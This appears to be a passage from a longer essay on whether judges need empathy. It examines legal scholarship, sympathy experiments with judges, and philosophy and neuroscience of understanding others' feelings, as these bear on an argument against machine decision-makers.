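Colby's argument begins with legal doctrine, not with an assumption that judges ought to be kind. Much of American law requires courts to decide whether something was reasonable, or to balance one interest against another. In some states, a judge hearing a self-defence plea must consider both how things looked to the defendant and what a reasonable person in his situation would have done. In a harassment case, the court asks whether the victim found her workplace hostile and whether a reasonable person would have. To cancel a student loan, a bankruptcy court must find that repayment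 would be an undue hardship, and one court counted the psychological strain of owing the money.

To apply such a test, a court must estimate how much each outcome would burden each party. A judge who fails to appreciate one party's burden will give it too little weight, and in a close case may rule for the side that should have lost, which would be a legal mistake. Colby argues that a judge who thinks the law favours one party even slightly, but rules for the other, even out of pity, is behaving lawlessly.

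Colby is answering Orin Kerr, a law professor who read Obama differently. Kerr wrote that if the legal arguments favour one side by 55 to 45, a judge with a narrow view of the job must rule for that side. The kind of judge Obama described, he thought, would treat the case as open and side with the powerless. Colby replies that a judge applying a balancing test often can't tell which side has the stronger arguments until she understands what is at stake for both.

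### The search of Savana Redding

Colby's main example is the Supreme Court's *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009). Officials at an Arizona school suspected thirteen-year-old Savana Redding of bringing forbidden pills to school, including prescription-strength ibuprofen. They made her strip to her underwear and pull it away from her body in front of two staff members. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under a 1985 precedent, a school search had to be reasonably related to its purpose and "not excessively intrusive" given the pupil's age and sex and the nature of the offence. The Court therefore had to weigh the search's effect on Redding against the school's need for it.

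Some justices found her side hard to judge. Stephen Breyer asked her lawyer why this was a major thing, when children undress for gym, and said he was asking because he didn't know. Ruth Bader Ginsburg later remarked in an interview that her colleagues had never been a thirteen-year-old girl. David Souter suggested the principal might have reasoned that, because a pupil had recently become violently sick from a pill and other children had died from drugs, it was better to embarrass one child than to let another die. But he also said, according to Education Week (2009), that "at some point it gets silly" if officials are looking for something like an aspirin.

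The Court held by eight votes to one that the search was unconstitutional. Justice Souter wrote that the school had no reason to think that the pills were dangerous or that Redding had hidden them in her underwear. In weighing her interests, he relied on her account of the search as embarrassing, frightening and humiliating. The summary of the judgment reproduced by Lumen Learning also mentions, as evidence, the common reaction of other young people searched in the same way.

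Breyer joined the opinion, and Colby presents this as a judge overcoming a blind spot through empathy. It could be described just as well, and more simply, as a judge learning a fact he lacked. Breyer didn't know how a girl of that age experiences such a search, so he asked, and the Court had her testimony and evidence about other children to answer him. Nobody knows whether he felt any of her humiliation. The school's case for the search also mattered a great deal, and it depended on how dangerous the pills were and where she was likely to have put them.

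Colby criticises the dissenter, Clarence Thomas, for empathising with the administrators' difficulties while ignoring the girl's embarrassment. But according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case (2009), Thomas also thought that judges should not interfere with decisions school administrators make to keep pupils safe. Someone could believe that and still understand what the search was like for her.

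### Empathy that passes for neutrality

People empathise most easily with people like themselves. Bandes (2015), in *Empathy and Article III*, argues that this empathy takes so little effort that nobody notices it. A judge who immediately sees why a company wanted to cut its costs appears neutral, while one who must work to understand why a poor tenant missed a hearing appears to be taking sides. Bandes quotes Alex Kozinski, a federal appeals judge, who observed that no truly poor people become federal judges. On her reading, Obama was complaining that the Supreme Court's existing empathy was too one-sided.

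Colby gives an example from 1991, when Antonin Scalia suggested in a Supreme Court opinion that common sense supported stopping young men who scatter at the sight of the police. Running looks like a sign of guilt to a police officer, but a Black teenager who had heard of officers beating or humiliating boys like him might run even if he had nothing to hide. If Scalia overlooked this, he lacked knowledge of how some people experience the police. He could have gained it either by imagining himself in the boy's place or by reading the evidence.

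Bandes (2009) argues in *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law* that judges can correct their blind spots a little by being aware of them, but that a bench with varied backgrounds works better, because justices, like other people, decide better when colleagues challenge them. Colby cites a study of appeals courts in which male judges became 12 to 14 per cent more likely to rule for the plaintiff in sex discrimination cases when a woman sat on the panel. In most other kinds of case, her presence made no difference. The men may have learned something from her or simply deferred to her. Sandra Day O'Connor gave a clearer account of learning from a colleague. She said that hearing about the experiences of Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice, was important to her because she had never known what it was like to belong to a minority that most of society cared little about.

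Lee (2013), in *Judging Judges*, goes further and proposes empathy as the test of whether a judge is impartial. Lee focuses on employment discrimination cases, which judges often decide by "summary judgment", using written submissions before any jury hears the case. Lee cites a study of 1,672 federal cases from seven cities. White judges ruled for the employer at this stage 61 per cent of the time, and minority judges 38 per cent. Only 100 of the cases reached trial.

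That is a large gap for people who are supposed to act as neutral umpires, but it doesn't show who was right. White judges may have undervalued the workers' evidence, or minority judges may have overvalued it, and the cases before the two groups may have differed. Observers who use empathy as a test may also attribute it to whichever judges reach the results they like. Lee's proposal that judges write full opinions addressing every party's perspective is easier to check, because a reader can see whether an opinion deals with the worker's account but can't see whether the judge felt anything.

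### A sentencing judge's view

Denny Chin spent almost sixteen years as a federal trial judge. His court assigned him 699 criminal cases with 1,256 defendants, and the great majority ended in conviction. In *Sentencing*, Chin (2012) says that empathy should play no part in deciding what the law is, which judges learn from statutes, precedents and legal principles. But he considers it essential in sentencing.

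Before a federal judge sentences a defendant, the probation department normally interviews him and reports on his education, work, finances and family. Defence lawyers send in medical records, family photographs, and letters from relatives and employers. At the hearing, the victims, both sides' lawyers and the defendant have a right to speak. Chin remembers a murder victim's daughter who listed the events her father would miss, including her wedding, and told the defendant that she forgave him. In the case of the mother who stole from her employer, the judge would hear about both her fear for her children and the employer's anger.

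Chin uses "empathy" to mean the capacity to understand and appreciate other people's perspectives, and he says he doesn't mean feeling sorry for them. Empathy need not lead to leniency, and Chin himself sentenced the fraudster Bernard Madoff to 150 years in prison. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Law review hosts public figures to discuss prison system* (2011), he later told a law school audience that he had never thought Madoff truly remorseful. A judge has to detect whether a defendant feels remorse, but has no reason to share it.

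Sentencing is also where uneven empathy can do the most damage, because the law gives judges so much discretion there. *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* argues that weaker empathy for Black Americans contributes to their longer prison sentences.

### The case for leaving empathy out

Law & Liberty's *The Emptiness of Empathetic Judging* objects that empathy gives judges no way of deciding. In a dispute over racial preferences in university admissions, a judge can empathise both with the minority students who hope to get in and with the applicants who lose a place because of their race, but she still has to choose between them.

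Bandes accepts this. She thinks empathy shows a judge what is at stake for each litigant but does not help decide whose claim should prevail. Colby openly disagrees with her, because under a balancing test the stakes are part of what determines the legal answer. Their views are closer than they sound, since empathy can help a judge estimate the weight of each side's interests, but the law has to determine how those weights affect the outcome, and it is often vague about this. In Redding's case, the precedent forbade "excessively" intrusive searches without specifying how much humiliation a given danger would justify, so two justices who understood the girl and the principal equally well could still have disagreed.

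The Law & Liberty essay also warns that empathy favours whoever is in the courtroom. If a judge lets a poor debtor out of a contract, lenders may become more reluctant to lend to other poor people, who are not in court to object. Colby replies that a good judge empathises with everyone the ruling affects, including people outside the case. This is hard when those people are future borrowers whom nobody can name, and economics would probably help the judge more than empathy in predicting how the ruling would affect them.

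Other critics start from the purpose of law. Fissell (2016), in *Modern Critiques of Judicial Empathy*, combines several of their views into one argument. The federal judge J. Harvie Wilkinson holds that law should make life stable and predictable, which requires rules that people can know in advance. The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler thought legislators may weigh a measure's gains and losses, but courts must decide on principle. Edward Whelan, a former clerk to Scalia, adds that legislators will make plenty of mistakes, but voters can at least replace them. Wilkinson responds to calls for judges with more varied backgrounds by arguing that democratic politics already brings people's different experiences into the law.

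Defenders of empathy often say that such critics have confused it with sympathy. Fissell thinks this reply misses the point, because the critics believe that any emotional influence distorts a judgement, even if the judge tries to empathise with everybody. Colby admits that empathy might slide into sympathy. He suggests this may have happened to Samuel Alito, who dissented alone when the Court protected protesters at a soldier's funeral and again when it struck down a ban on videos of animal cruelty. Psychologists have also found that people asked to empathise with one person will treat others unfairly for her sake, although Colby points out that the participants heard only one side.

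Scalia proposed that courts replace balancing tests with clear rules wherever they could, though he conceded that they could never eliminate balancing. Colby adds that making the rules takes the same understanding of the people they affect. For example, when the Supreme Court decided that police officers are generally not liable to bystanders hurt in high-speed chases, it considered the pressure on officers who must act decisively and show restraint at once. This is a fair reply to Scalia, but it doesn't help the argument against machines. If people use empathy to make a rule, whoever applies it may not need any, as with the housing office that always moves the more recent tenant.

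### Must the judge feel anything?

These writers all defend "empathy", but they disagree about whether it includes feeling. Colby defines it as the ability to see a situation from another person's perspective and to feel that person's emotions. Lee also includes both thought and emotion. Bandes adopts a definition in which the judge experiences the other person's emotions "to some degree", but says that empathy centres on the effort to understand. Chin mentions only understanding and appreciation. Breyer, in an interview that Lee quotes, described empathy as the ability to envision the practical consequences of a decision for other people, which doesn't obviously involve feeling.

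The argument against machines needs something like Colby's definition, but his argument from legal doctrine doesn't support the part about feeling. Under the tests he cites, a judge must decide how frightened or humiliated a person was, or what a reasonable person would have thought or done. A judge who decided this correctly while feeling nothing would have applied the law correctly. Perhaps the hardest case for this view is self-defence, where Colby says the judge must "internalize" the panic of someone whose life may be in danger. A person who had never been afraid might expect a man facing a knife to stop and consider his options. But Oliver Wendell Holmes warned courts against that mistake in 1921, and a judge can follow his warning without feeling panic.

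In a footnote, Colby gives another reason for including feeling. If all reasoning has an emotional component, judges can't help being moved, so they should feel the emotional perspective of every party, not only of those they naturally favour. This is a good reason for a human judge to try to feel with both sides, but not a reason to want feelings in a decision-maker that has none.

Bandes gives feeling a different role, which is to motivate a judge to make the effort of understanding an unfamiliar person. She notes that psychopaths can have insight into other people without any concern for them. A decision-maker with no concern for Redding might never have asked why the search was so bad. Court procedure can partly make up for a lack of concern, since the victims and the defendant have a right to speak at sentencing whether or not the judge is curious, but nobody can write down in advance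 every question a judge ought to ask.

In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges must consider a young suspect's age when deciding whether he would have felt free to leave a police interview. Justice Alito objected that a sixty-year-old judge would have to see the interview through the eyes of an average fifteen-year-old, forty-five years after being that age. A machine has never been fifteen or felt afraid of a police officer. If judging such a fear accurately requires having felt fear, the balancing tests would support premise 3 after all. But the tests specify only what a judge must find out, not whether finding it out requires having felt fear.

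## Does feeling with others make decisions less fair?

A judge applying a balancing test has to find out how frightened or humiliated someone was, and people disagree about whether she must share those feelings to do it. Some critics of empathy think sharing them would make her worse at the job. If they are right, the argument against machines is wrong to count the ability to share feelings as a qualification. But affective sharing could be harmful and still necessary, as surgery is, so these critics have to show both that it does damage and that a decider can manage without it.

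The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) and the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016) both attacked empathy in works titled *Against Empathy*. By empathy they mean affective sharing. Bloom does not object to cognitive empathy, which he regards as a form of intelligence that con men and torturers also find useful.

### Condemning a robber without feeling robbed

Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but denies that they are feelings we share with anyone. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, while an onlooker who condemns the robber feels anger. Someone who is helped feels grateful, while someone who approves of the helper feels admiration. We also condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and pickpocketing even when the victim hasn't noticed it yet.

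People often cite psychopaths as proof that nobody can learn right from wrong without empathy. Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so the punishments that teach other children have little effect on them.

Prinz's most relevant argument for courts is that we can know about a harm without feeling it ourselves. If my remark hurts you and you tell me so, I have reason to regret it even if I feel none of your hurt. If the remark was wrong, it was wrong because it harmed you, and sharing your hurt would add nothing to the case against me. Prinz accepts that empathy sometimes alerts us to harm we would have missed, but he thinks it does so unreliably and that we could often get the same information in other ways.

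This is a good argument against premise 3, but it does little to support the case for machine judges. Prinz replaces shared feelings with anger, guilt and admiration, and on his theory a being with no emotions could not make moral judgements.

### The spotlight

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes us care more about whoever it falls on, but it lights only a small area, and our prejudices help aim it. He cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's observation that American television networks gave 18 times as much coverage to Natalee Holloway, a student who disappeared in Aruba in 2005, as to the mass killing in Darfur. This is weak evidence about empathy because editors choose stories for many reasons. Bloom also cites laboratory studies in which people cared more about one person than about eight when the experimenters drew attention to that person as an individual.

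Bloom's best example for criminal justice is the Massachusetts programme that gave prisoners temporary leave. The state ended it after one prisoner, Willie Horton, committed a rape and an assault while on leave. Bloom says that even at the time, analyses suggested the programme was reducing crime. Suppose, to invent some figures, that such a programme leads to 5 assaults a year by prisoners on leave but prevents 12 by helping prisoners settle better after their release. Ending it would mean 7 more assaults a year. But a parole board that relied on affective sharing would count only the 5, because those victims can be identified and nobody can know who the other 12 would have been.

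Feeling for victims can also make people more punitive. Bloom's team told participants about an invented atrocity in which kidnappers in Egypt or Kenya tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. More empathic participants favoured more aggressive responses.

Bloom proposes rational compassion instead, meaning concern for people's welfare guided by careful reasoning. He accepts Hume's point that reasoning alone doesn't move anyone to act, but thinks compassion can supply the motive. He cites research by the neuroscientist Tania Singer with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, which found that compassion and sharing others' pain activated different parts of the brain. Sharing others' pain exhausted people, while compassion made them more willing to help. Bloom's uncle, when he had cancer, preferred calm, honest doctors to those who mirrored his anxiety.

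Prinz proposes a similar alternative, which he calls concern. Someone watching an addict take another dose might feel her euphoria through empathy, but would worry about her out of concern. In this case the worry, which the addict doesn't feel, is a better guide to her interests than the shared euphoria.

### The girl on the waiting list

Both critics cite an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a dying girl whom a treatment could make more comfortable. Other children were ahead of her on the waiting list because they had waited longer or needed the treatment more. Participants could move her up, knowing that another child would then move down. About a third of those asked to listen objectively moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt, according to *Feeling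 No Pain*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to tasks. Those whom the researchers had led to feel for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. The participants who did so still agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral, but they acted against that judgement because they wanted to help.

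The waiting-list result has two weaknesses as evidence against affective sharing. Batson told the comparison group to be objective, so some of the gap may come from those people suppressing their normal reaction. He also measured "empathy" by asking how sympathetic, warm and compassionate people felt, and people can feel all of that without sharing Sheri's pain. The experiment therefore counts against compassion at least as much as against sharing, which is awkward for Bloom. He could answer that *rational* compassion would extend to every child on the list. But then the reasoning protects the other children, and compassion without it might do as much damage as empathy.

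Later experiments with money have had mixed results. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016) reports that players normally divided the money about equally, but gave away more than 70 per cent after seeing the recipient suffer and being encouraged to empathise. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* describes a study in which 474 players could either split €10 equally or keep €8. A perspective-taking exercise made them feel more empathy for an unknown recipient, but they were no more generous. A sample this large would almost certainly have revealed an effect of the usual size. The results may differ because players in the first study saw the recipient suffer. The second study also couldn't have detected favouritism like that shown to Sheri, because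 its players couldn't give the other person more than half.

More recent work suggests that concern can change what people regard as fair. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 participants rated a 90–10 split. When the researchers had induced concern for the person responsible, the average fairness rating rose from 1.15 to 2.16 and moral outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94. *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* found that inducing empathy made people accept more unfair offers, especially if they already tended to be cooperative. The first study is small, and both are about dividing money, but they suggest a subtler danger than Batson's. If concern shifts a judge's sense of what is fair, she has no reason to stop herself, as she might if she knew she was bending a rule.

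### Whose pain registers

Empathy also favours people like ourselves. Prinz cites a 2009 brain-imaging study by Xu and colleagues in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group than to that of the other. In 2010 Gutsell and Inzlicht reported weaker responses among white participants to people of South Asian and African descent. Bloom describes a European experiment in which male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. If the man supported their team, brain regions associated with their own pain became active. If he supported a rival, that response was weaker and regions associated with pleasure became more active.

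Of the two kinds of study, the football one is more revealing because the club a stranger supports is a trivial fact about them. But none of the participants in either kind of study had to decide anything, and a judge who responds weakly to a defendant's pain might still give him the right sentence. *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* argues that uneven empathy probably also contributes to racial disparities in capital sentencing, but other causes, including stereotypes about who is dangerous, could produce the same disparities.

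Prinz argues that the bias is built into empathy, which he thinks serves to align the feelings of people who are close to each other. He thinks anger and guilt are easier to correct because they respond to kinds of action, such as theft or genocide, whoever the victim is. He suggests that when our anger is biased, empathy may be the cause. This is speculative, since people can excuse in a friend what would enrage them in an enemy without sharing anyone's feelings.

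### Sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants

Most of this research used volunteers, but judges have training and professional reasons to put their feelings aside. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested whether judges do. Between 2008 and 2013 they gave short hypothetical cases to about 1,800 American and Canadian judges at training events. Each judge read one version of a case without knowing that colleagues were reading another with the same law but a different person.

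In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this was forgery of an identification document. In one version he was trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and in the other a drug cartel had hired him to track down a thief. His motive was legally irrelevant, yet 60 per cent of judges ruled against the man hired by the cartel and only 44 per cent against the father.

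| What the judges decided | Less sympathetic version | More sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled that the false visa was forgery | Cartel's man: 60% | Father: 44% |
| Accepted a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest for marijuana | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% |
| Ruled against a policy of strip-searching everyone entering jail | Armed robber: 50% | Student protester: 84% |
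| Cancelled a credit card debt | Holidaymaker: 32% | Person caring for a sick mother: 52% |
| Admitted evidence from a disputed drug test | Heroin: 55% | Marijuana: 44% |

In a sixth experiment, judges set punitive damages against a businessman who had poisoned a lake. The median award was $1.5 million in the versions where an outsider had injured a resident of the judge's own state, and $1 million in the others.

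The results varied. The drug-test gap was only marginally significant across all the judges. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, accepting the statement in 74 and 76 per cent of cases. In an early version of the strip-search study, Ohio appeals judges were somewhat less favourable to a nun than to a robber, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Wistrich and colleagues say they chose close legal questions and extreme characters, and that the carer's motives might legitimately bear on whether she had committed fraud. They conclude that feelings influence how judges use their discretion, and don't claim that judges ignore clear law.

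In *Why Choose?*, the legal scholar Terry Maroney objects to the choice between heart and head. She accepts that the experiments are strong evidence of an "affect heuristic", the tendency to let a general like or dislike sway a judgement, but denies that they tell us about judicial emotion more broadly. This matters for premise 3 because nobody measured whether the judges shared the father's dread. They may simply have liked him better than a hired killer. The experiments show that judges' sympathies can distort legal rulings, but not that sharing a feeling distorts them more than liking someone does.

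### Grief in the sentencing hearing

American courts have faced a similar problem with victim impact statements, in which victims or their relatives describe what a crime has done to them. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that prosecutors could not use them when a jury was deciding whether to impose the death penalty. The majority worried that the sentence might depend on how well a family could express its grief, or on whether the victim had a family at all. A killer usually doesn't know either, and neither makes him more to blame.

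The Court reversed itself four years later in *Payne v. Tennessee*. Pervis Payne had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter, and the woman's mother told the jury that her daughter's surviving son cried for them. The justices held, six to three, that the Constitution allows such evidence. They thought it unfair to stop the state from showing the jury what the victims' deaths had meant when a defendant may present almost anything in his favour.

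In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Kelly v. California*, in which the jury had watched a film of the victim's life set to music. *Emotions in judging*, part of *How Emotions Are Made*, records that Justices Stevens, Breyer and Souter thought the emotional power of such material made it especially prejudicial. Stevens feared a "verdict based on sentiment, rather than reasoned judgment."

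Research on jurors gives some support to the worry in *Booth*. Prinz cites work by Tsoudis (2002) in which jurors gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. A court may have good reason to consider the harm to a family, but how visibly relatives weep is poor evidence of its size, since some people go quiet when they grieve. Under *Payne*, both sides get a hearing, but one may still move jurors more than the other.

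### The defence of impersonal rules

Weber thought a bureaucracy worked better the more completely it kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. Nobody then needs to charm the official or resemble him. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Schenk cites alongside Weber, held that rules give procedures their legitimacy in modern societies. Even if two parents competing for one school place disagree about which child deserves it, both may accept a rule that the school published before they applied.

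The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison explain why scientists came to prefer photographs to drawings. Makers of anatomical and botanical atlases used to correct their specimens, drawing an idealised leaf instead of the one in front of them. In the nineteenth century many of them came to distrust their own judgement of what was typical, and gave up some insight to keep their expectations out of their images. A judge who sentences the mother and another thief by a fixed scale makes a similar trade. The scale may miss something important about the mother's children, but it stops the judge from favouring her because she reminds him of his sister. Schenk notes that one can measure this kind of objectivity by how far different observers agree.

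Agreement does not prove fairness, however. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 5 grams of crack cocaine, but required 500 grams of powder cocaine for the same minimum. Most people convicted of crack offences in federal court were Black. A judge who applied the rule exactly, with no feeling for anybody, still reproduced the disparity. Congress reduced the ratio from 100:1 to 18:1 in 2010.

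Still, unfairness is easier to challenge when it is written down. Critics could calculate the ratio between the two figures and campaign against it. A judge's weaker sympathy for some defendants leaves no such text, and researchers needed experiments on hundreds of judges to detect effects of that kind. This is a reason to prefer rules that people can inspect, but not a program whose workings nobody can follow.

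### Can a judge correct for sympathy?

Defenders of empathy have three main replies. One is that judges should empathise with everyone affected, in turn, as Colby recommends. The strip-search experiment offers partial support. Wistrich and colleagues told some judges that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Support for the student fell from 84 to 65 per cent, while support for the robber barely moved, from 50 to 51, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 14. That change could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers also only reminded the judges that other people existed, and did not ask them to feel anything for those people. Prinz cites evidence that people have less empathy for two identifiable victims than for one, which suggests that empathy does not increase with the number of people. Thinking about absent people may well make decisions fairer,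 but there is little evidence that feeling for all of them does.

A second reply is to use empathy to gather the facts and rules to decide. This fits Prinz's concession that empathy can alert us to harm, and Bloom would accept a version of it. He doubts that he can know what it is like to be a Black teenager afraid of the police, and thinks he should listen to such people and then apply principles of justice. But it is difficult for one person to keep the two stages separate. In the visa case, federal judges could have ruled identically on forgery and then shown the father mercy in sentencing, where they could properly consider motives. Instead, their sympathy affected both decisions. Batson's participants also knew what fairness required and departed from it. Dividing the work between two people would probably be more effective. A probation officer could sit with the mother and write down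 what she fears, and a judge who had not seen her cry could then apply the sentencing rules to the report.

The remaining reply is that people can train or correct their empathy. In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2013) draws on Hume, Smith and modern psychology to argue that partiality is much less of a problem for empathic reactions that people have learned to regulate than for raw ones. Hume's general point of view is an early version of this idea. Prinz calls it bad psychology because people rarely take up such a standpoint and empathy is probably the main obstacle.

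The experiments with judges mostly support Prinz on this point. In the visa case, the gap between the two defendants was 13 points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones, so experience had not reduced it. Bankruptcy judges favoured the carer even though they decide such questions all the time. The Canadian criminal specialists are an encouraging exception, but there were only 36 of them. None of these judges had been trained to regulate empathy, so Kauppinen's proposal remains largely untested on the people who would need it.

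Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, reject the opposition between thinking and feeling that Bloom's title suggests. They may be right about altruism, where only the giver bears the burden of being more generous. A court or a hospital distributes burdens among other people, so anything it gives one person out of sympathy comes from someone else. There, the evidence favours keeping sympathy out of the final decision, provided someone has first understood what each person stands to suffer. Prinz and Bloom both assume that people can understand this from testimony without feeling it themselves.

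## Can one understand a feeling without having it?

Prinz and Bloom assume that a judge can learn from testimony what somebody stands to suffer. This conflicts with premise 3, which implies that a decider who heard and believed everything about the mother's fear would still not understand her without sharing that fear. A machine can take in testimony, so the argument against machine deciders depends heavily on premise 3.

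### Seeing why a fear makes sense

*Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (Bailey, 2022) offers perhaps the best argument that testimony leaves something out. Olivia Bailey starts from the idea that emotions shape how we see things. If I am angry about a betrayal, it looks to me like something that calls for anger. I may decide later that I overreacted, but I can't be angry while seeing nothing to be angry about. So if a judge imagines the mother's position vividly enough to feel some of her dread, losing the children will look dreadful to the judge too, who will then see at first hand why the mother feels as she does. Bailey calls this "humane understanding" and thinks only empathy can provide it. She also thinks people deeply need others to understand them this way, so empathizing with someone is itself a way of caring for them.

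A judge can use humane understanding to see that an emotion is intelligible, but courts usually need to know whether it is reasonable. Suppose a man claims self-defence after attacking a Black stranger who asked him for directions. A judge who imagined holding the man's racist beliefs might find his panic intelligible from the inside, but the panic would still be unreasonable.

Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, makes a similar distinction between knowing that something is bad and fully grasping it. In his example from *Les Misérables*, Jean, an embittered former convict, steals an orphan boy's only money although he knows it is wrong. He faces up to the wrong only afterwards, when he lies awake all night weeping with guilt and shame. Kauppinen concludes that emotion contributes a kind of understanding, and that this understanding matters more than any justification emotion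 gives our beliefs. The example is convincing, but Jean would have judged himself guilty before he wept, so his feelings deepened a judgment he had already made.

The legal theorist Maksymilian Del Mar (2017) argues in *Imagining by feeling* that feeling also makes judges more accurate. He treats empathy and sympathy as ways of thinking and evaluating, and argues that even a judge who is very good at both will better understand and describe a situation as another person experienced it if she actually feels compassion. Compassion can also distort her understanding, so Del Mar wants her to imagine several perspectives, including invented ones if necessary. He regards this as part of the rule of law, because everyone has a right to be heard and some people are hard to understand.

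If Del Mar is right, the argument against machines needs revising, because compassion is not the same as sharing another person's feelings. His view supports a broader premise, that a decider must have feelings of some kind, which would also exclude an unfeeling machine. But his claim is about how human imagination works, and the experiments in which judges bent the law for sympathetic defendants show how much his safeguards would have to correct.

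### What Mary could not learn from books

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. L. A. Paul applies the same idea to ordinary life in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that people who have never had a child can't know what having one will be like for them, however many parents they ask. A childless judge might therefore read an excellent probation report and still not know what it is like to wait to hear whether one's children will go into care.

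Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the judge must feel afraid during the hearing. Mary still knows what red looks like when she closes her eyes. Similarly, a judge who once lost his son in a crowd for an hour could calmly apply that memory to the mother's case. The argument shows at most that a decider must have had a relevant feeling at some time, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. Opponents of machine deciders can accept the weaker claim, since a machine that has never had any experiences has no such memories.

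But the weaker version creates trouble for human judges. Petraschka and Werner point out in *Empathic Understanding* that if we can learn what a state is like only by being in it, we can't empathise with people who have been through something we haven't. Yet these are the people we most need help to understand. On this view, a male judge couldn't understand Savana Redding's humiliation because he has never been a thirteen-year-old girl. One can reasonably reply that almost everyone has felt humiliated somehow, so the judge knows roughly what she went through, while a machine doesn't know even that. But this reply makes understanding a matter of degree, and then we need to know how much a decider loses by having less of it.

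The philosopher David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities when she sees the tomato, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red, but no new information. Suppose that before she leaves her room, she has to settle a dispute over whether a garage painted a car the shade of red the customer ordered. She could measure the light reflected by the paint, predict what ordinary customers would say about it, and rule correctly. Similarly, a judge needs to know how strong the mother's fear is, what causes it and what it leads her to do. Petraschka and Werner say it is not obvious why also knowing what an emotion is like would make someone better at explaining why a person has it or why she acted as she did.

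The comparison with paint is imperfect because an instrument can measure a shade of red, while how bad dread is depends largely on how it feels. Mary could not tell from her own experience whether a month of dread is worse than a broken arm. But she could find out from people who have been through both, or from what they would give up to avoid each, which is how Harsanyi thought we measure the strength of a preference. She would be relying on their experience, as a man does when he accepts that childbirth is painful.

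### Understanding by theory

Mary's method has defenders in the philosophy of mind. According to the "theory theory", a judge needs only general knowledge about how minds work and enough facts about the mother to infer what she feels. Simulation theorists think we mostly understand others' feelings without using such general knowledge.

Petraschka and Werner describe a difficulty for simulation theorists. Suppose a student has an oral exam in a few minutes. I can imagine being terrified or quite confident in her place, but I can't tell from imagining them which reaction is correct. To choose, I have to know something about her, such as how much she has prepared and whether exams usually frighten her. That looks very much like the knowledge the theory was supposed to supply. People are also poor at predicting their own future emotions, so my simulation may start from a mistake about how I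 would feel in her place.

A simulation theorist can reply that nobody knows enough psychology to calculate everything another person feels, and that using one's own mind as a model is a useful shortcut. This is probably true for humans, but a system that can learn from far more cases than any judge will ever hear might not need the shortcut. Some AI systems already do well on written tests of emotional understanding.

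### Shared pain in the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether people understand others' pain by sharing it. In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004) compared people's brain activity when they were in pain with their activity when a signal indicated that their partner was. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex were active in both cases, and this shared activity was stronger in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Feeling Others' Pain* (2013), Singer said later studies had confirmed that we use the brain's representations of our own emotions to understand other people's.

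Other researchers doubted this, because the same regions respond to many things besides pain. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) note that a survey of more than 3,500 brain-imaging studies found these two regions among the most frequently active in all kinds of tasks. They therefore looked for patterns across the whole brain that rose and fell with the intensity of pain. They applied heat of 46 to 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed them photographs of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. On average, participants rated the two experiences as equally intense.

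One pattern of brain activity, which earlier studies had linked to physical pain, distinguished the most painful heat from the least painful in every participant, but could not distinguish the worst pictured injuries from the mildest, getting only 32 per cent right. A second pattern, which the researchers derived from responses to the photographs, correctly ranked the pictured injuries in every participant but did no better than chance with heat. It lay largely in regions that people use to think about what others think and intend. Even within the insula and cingulate cortex, where both kinds of pain raised activity, the two patterns differed.

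Krishnan and colleagues admit that their method might miss some weaker similarity. People may also share less when they see a photograph of a stranger's foot than when a partner suffers. But if the researchers are right, someone who reports strong vicarious pain may not be in a state much like pain. Premise 3 would then disqualify human judges along with machines, unless its defenders counted any distress at another person's suffering as sharing it.

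Brain scans alone can't show whether people need the shared response to judge someone else's pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested this by reducing people's own pain. They persuaded about half of 102 participants that an inactive treatment was a powerful painkiller. Everyone then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them. The placebo group felt less pain, but also rated the other person's pain lower and found it less unpleasant to watch, even though the researchers had told them that the treatment didn't change the other person's pain. Activity in the insula and cingulate cortex fell as well. In a second experiment with 50 people, the researchers gave half of them naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, along with the placebo. The drug prevented the placebo from reducing either people's own pain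 or their estimates of the other person's.

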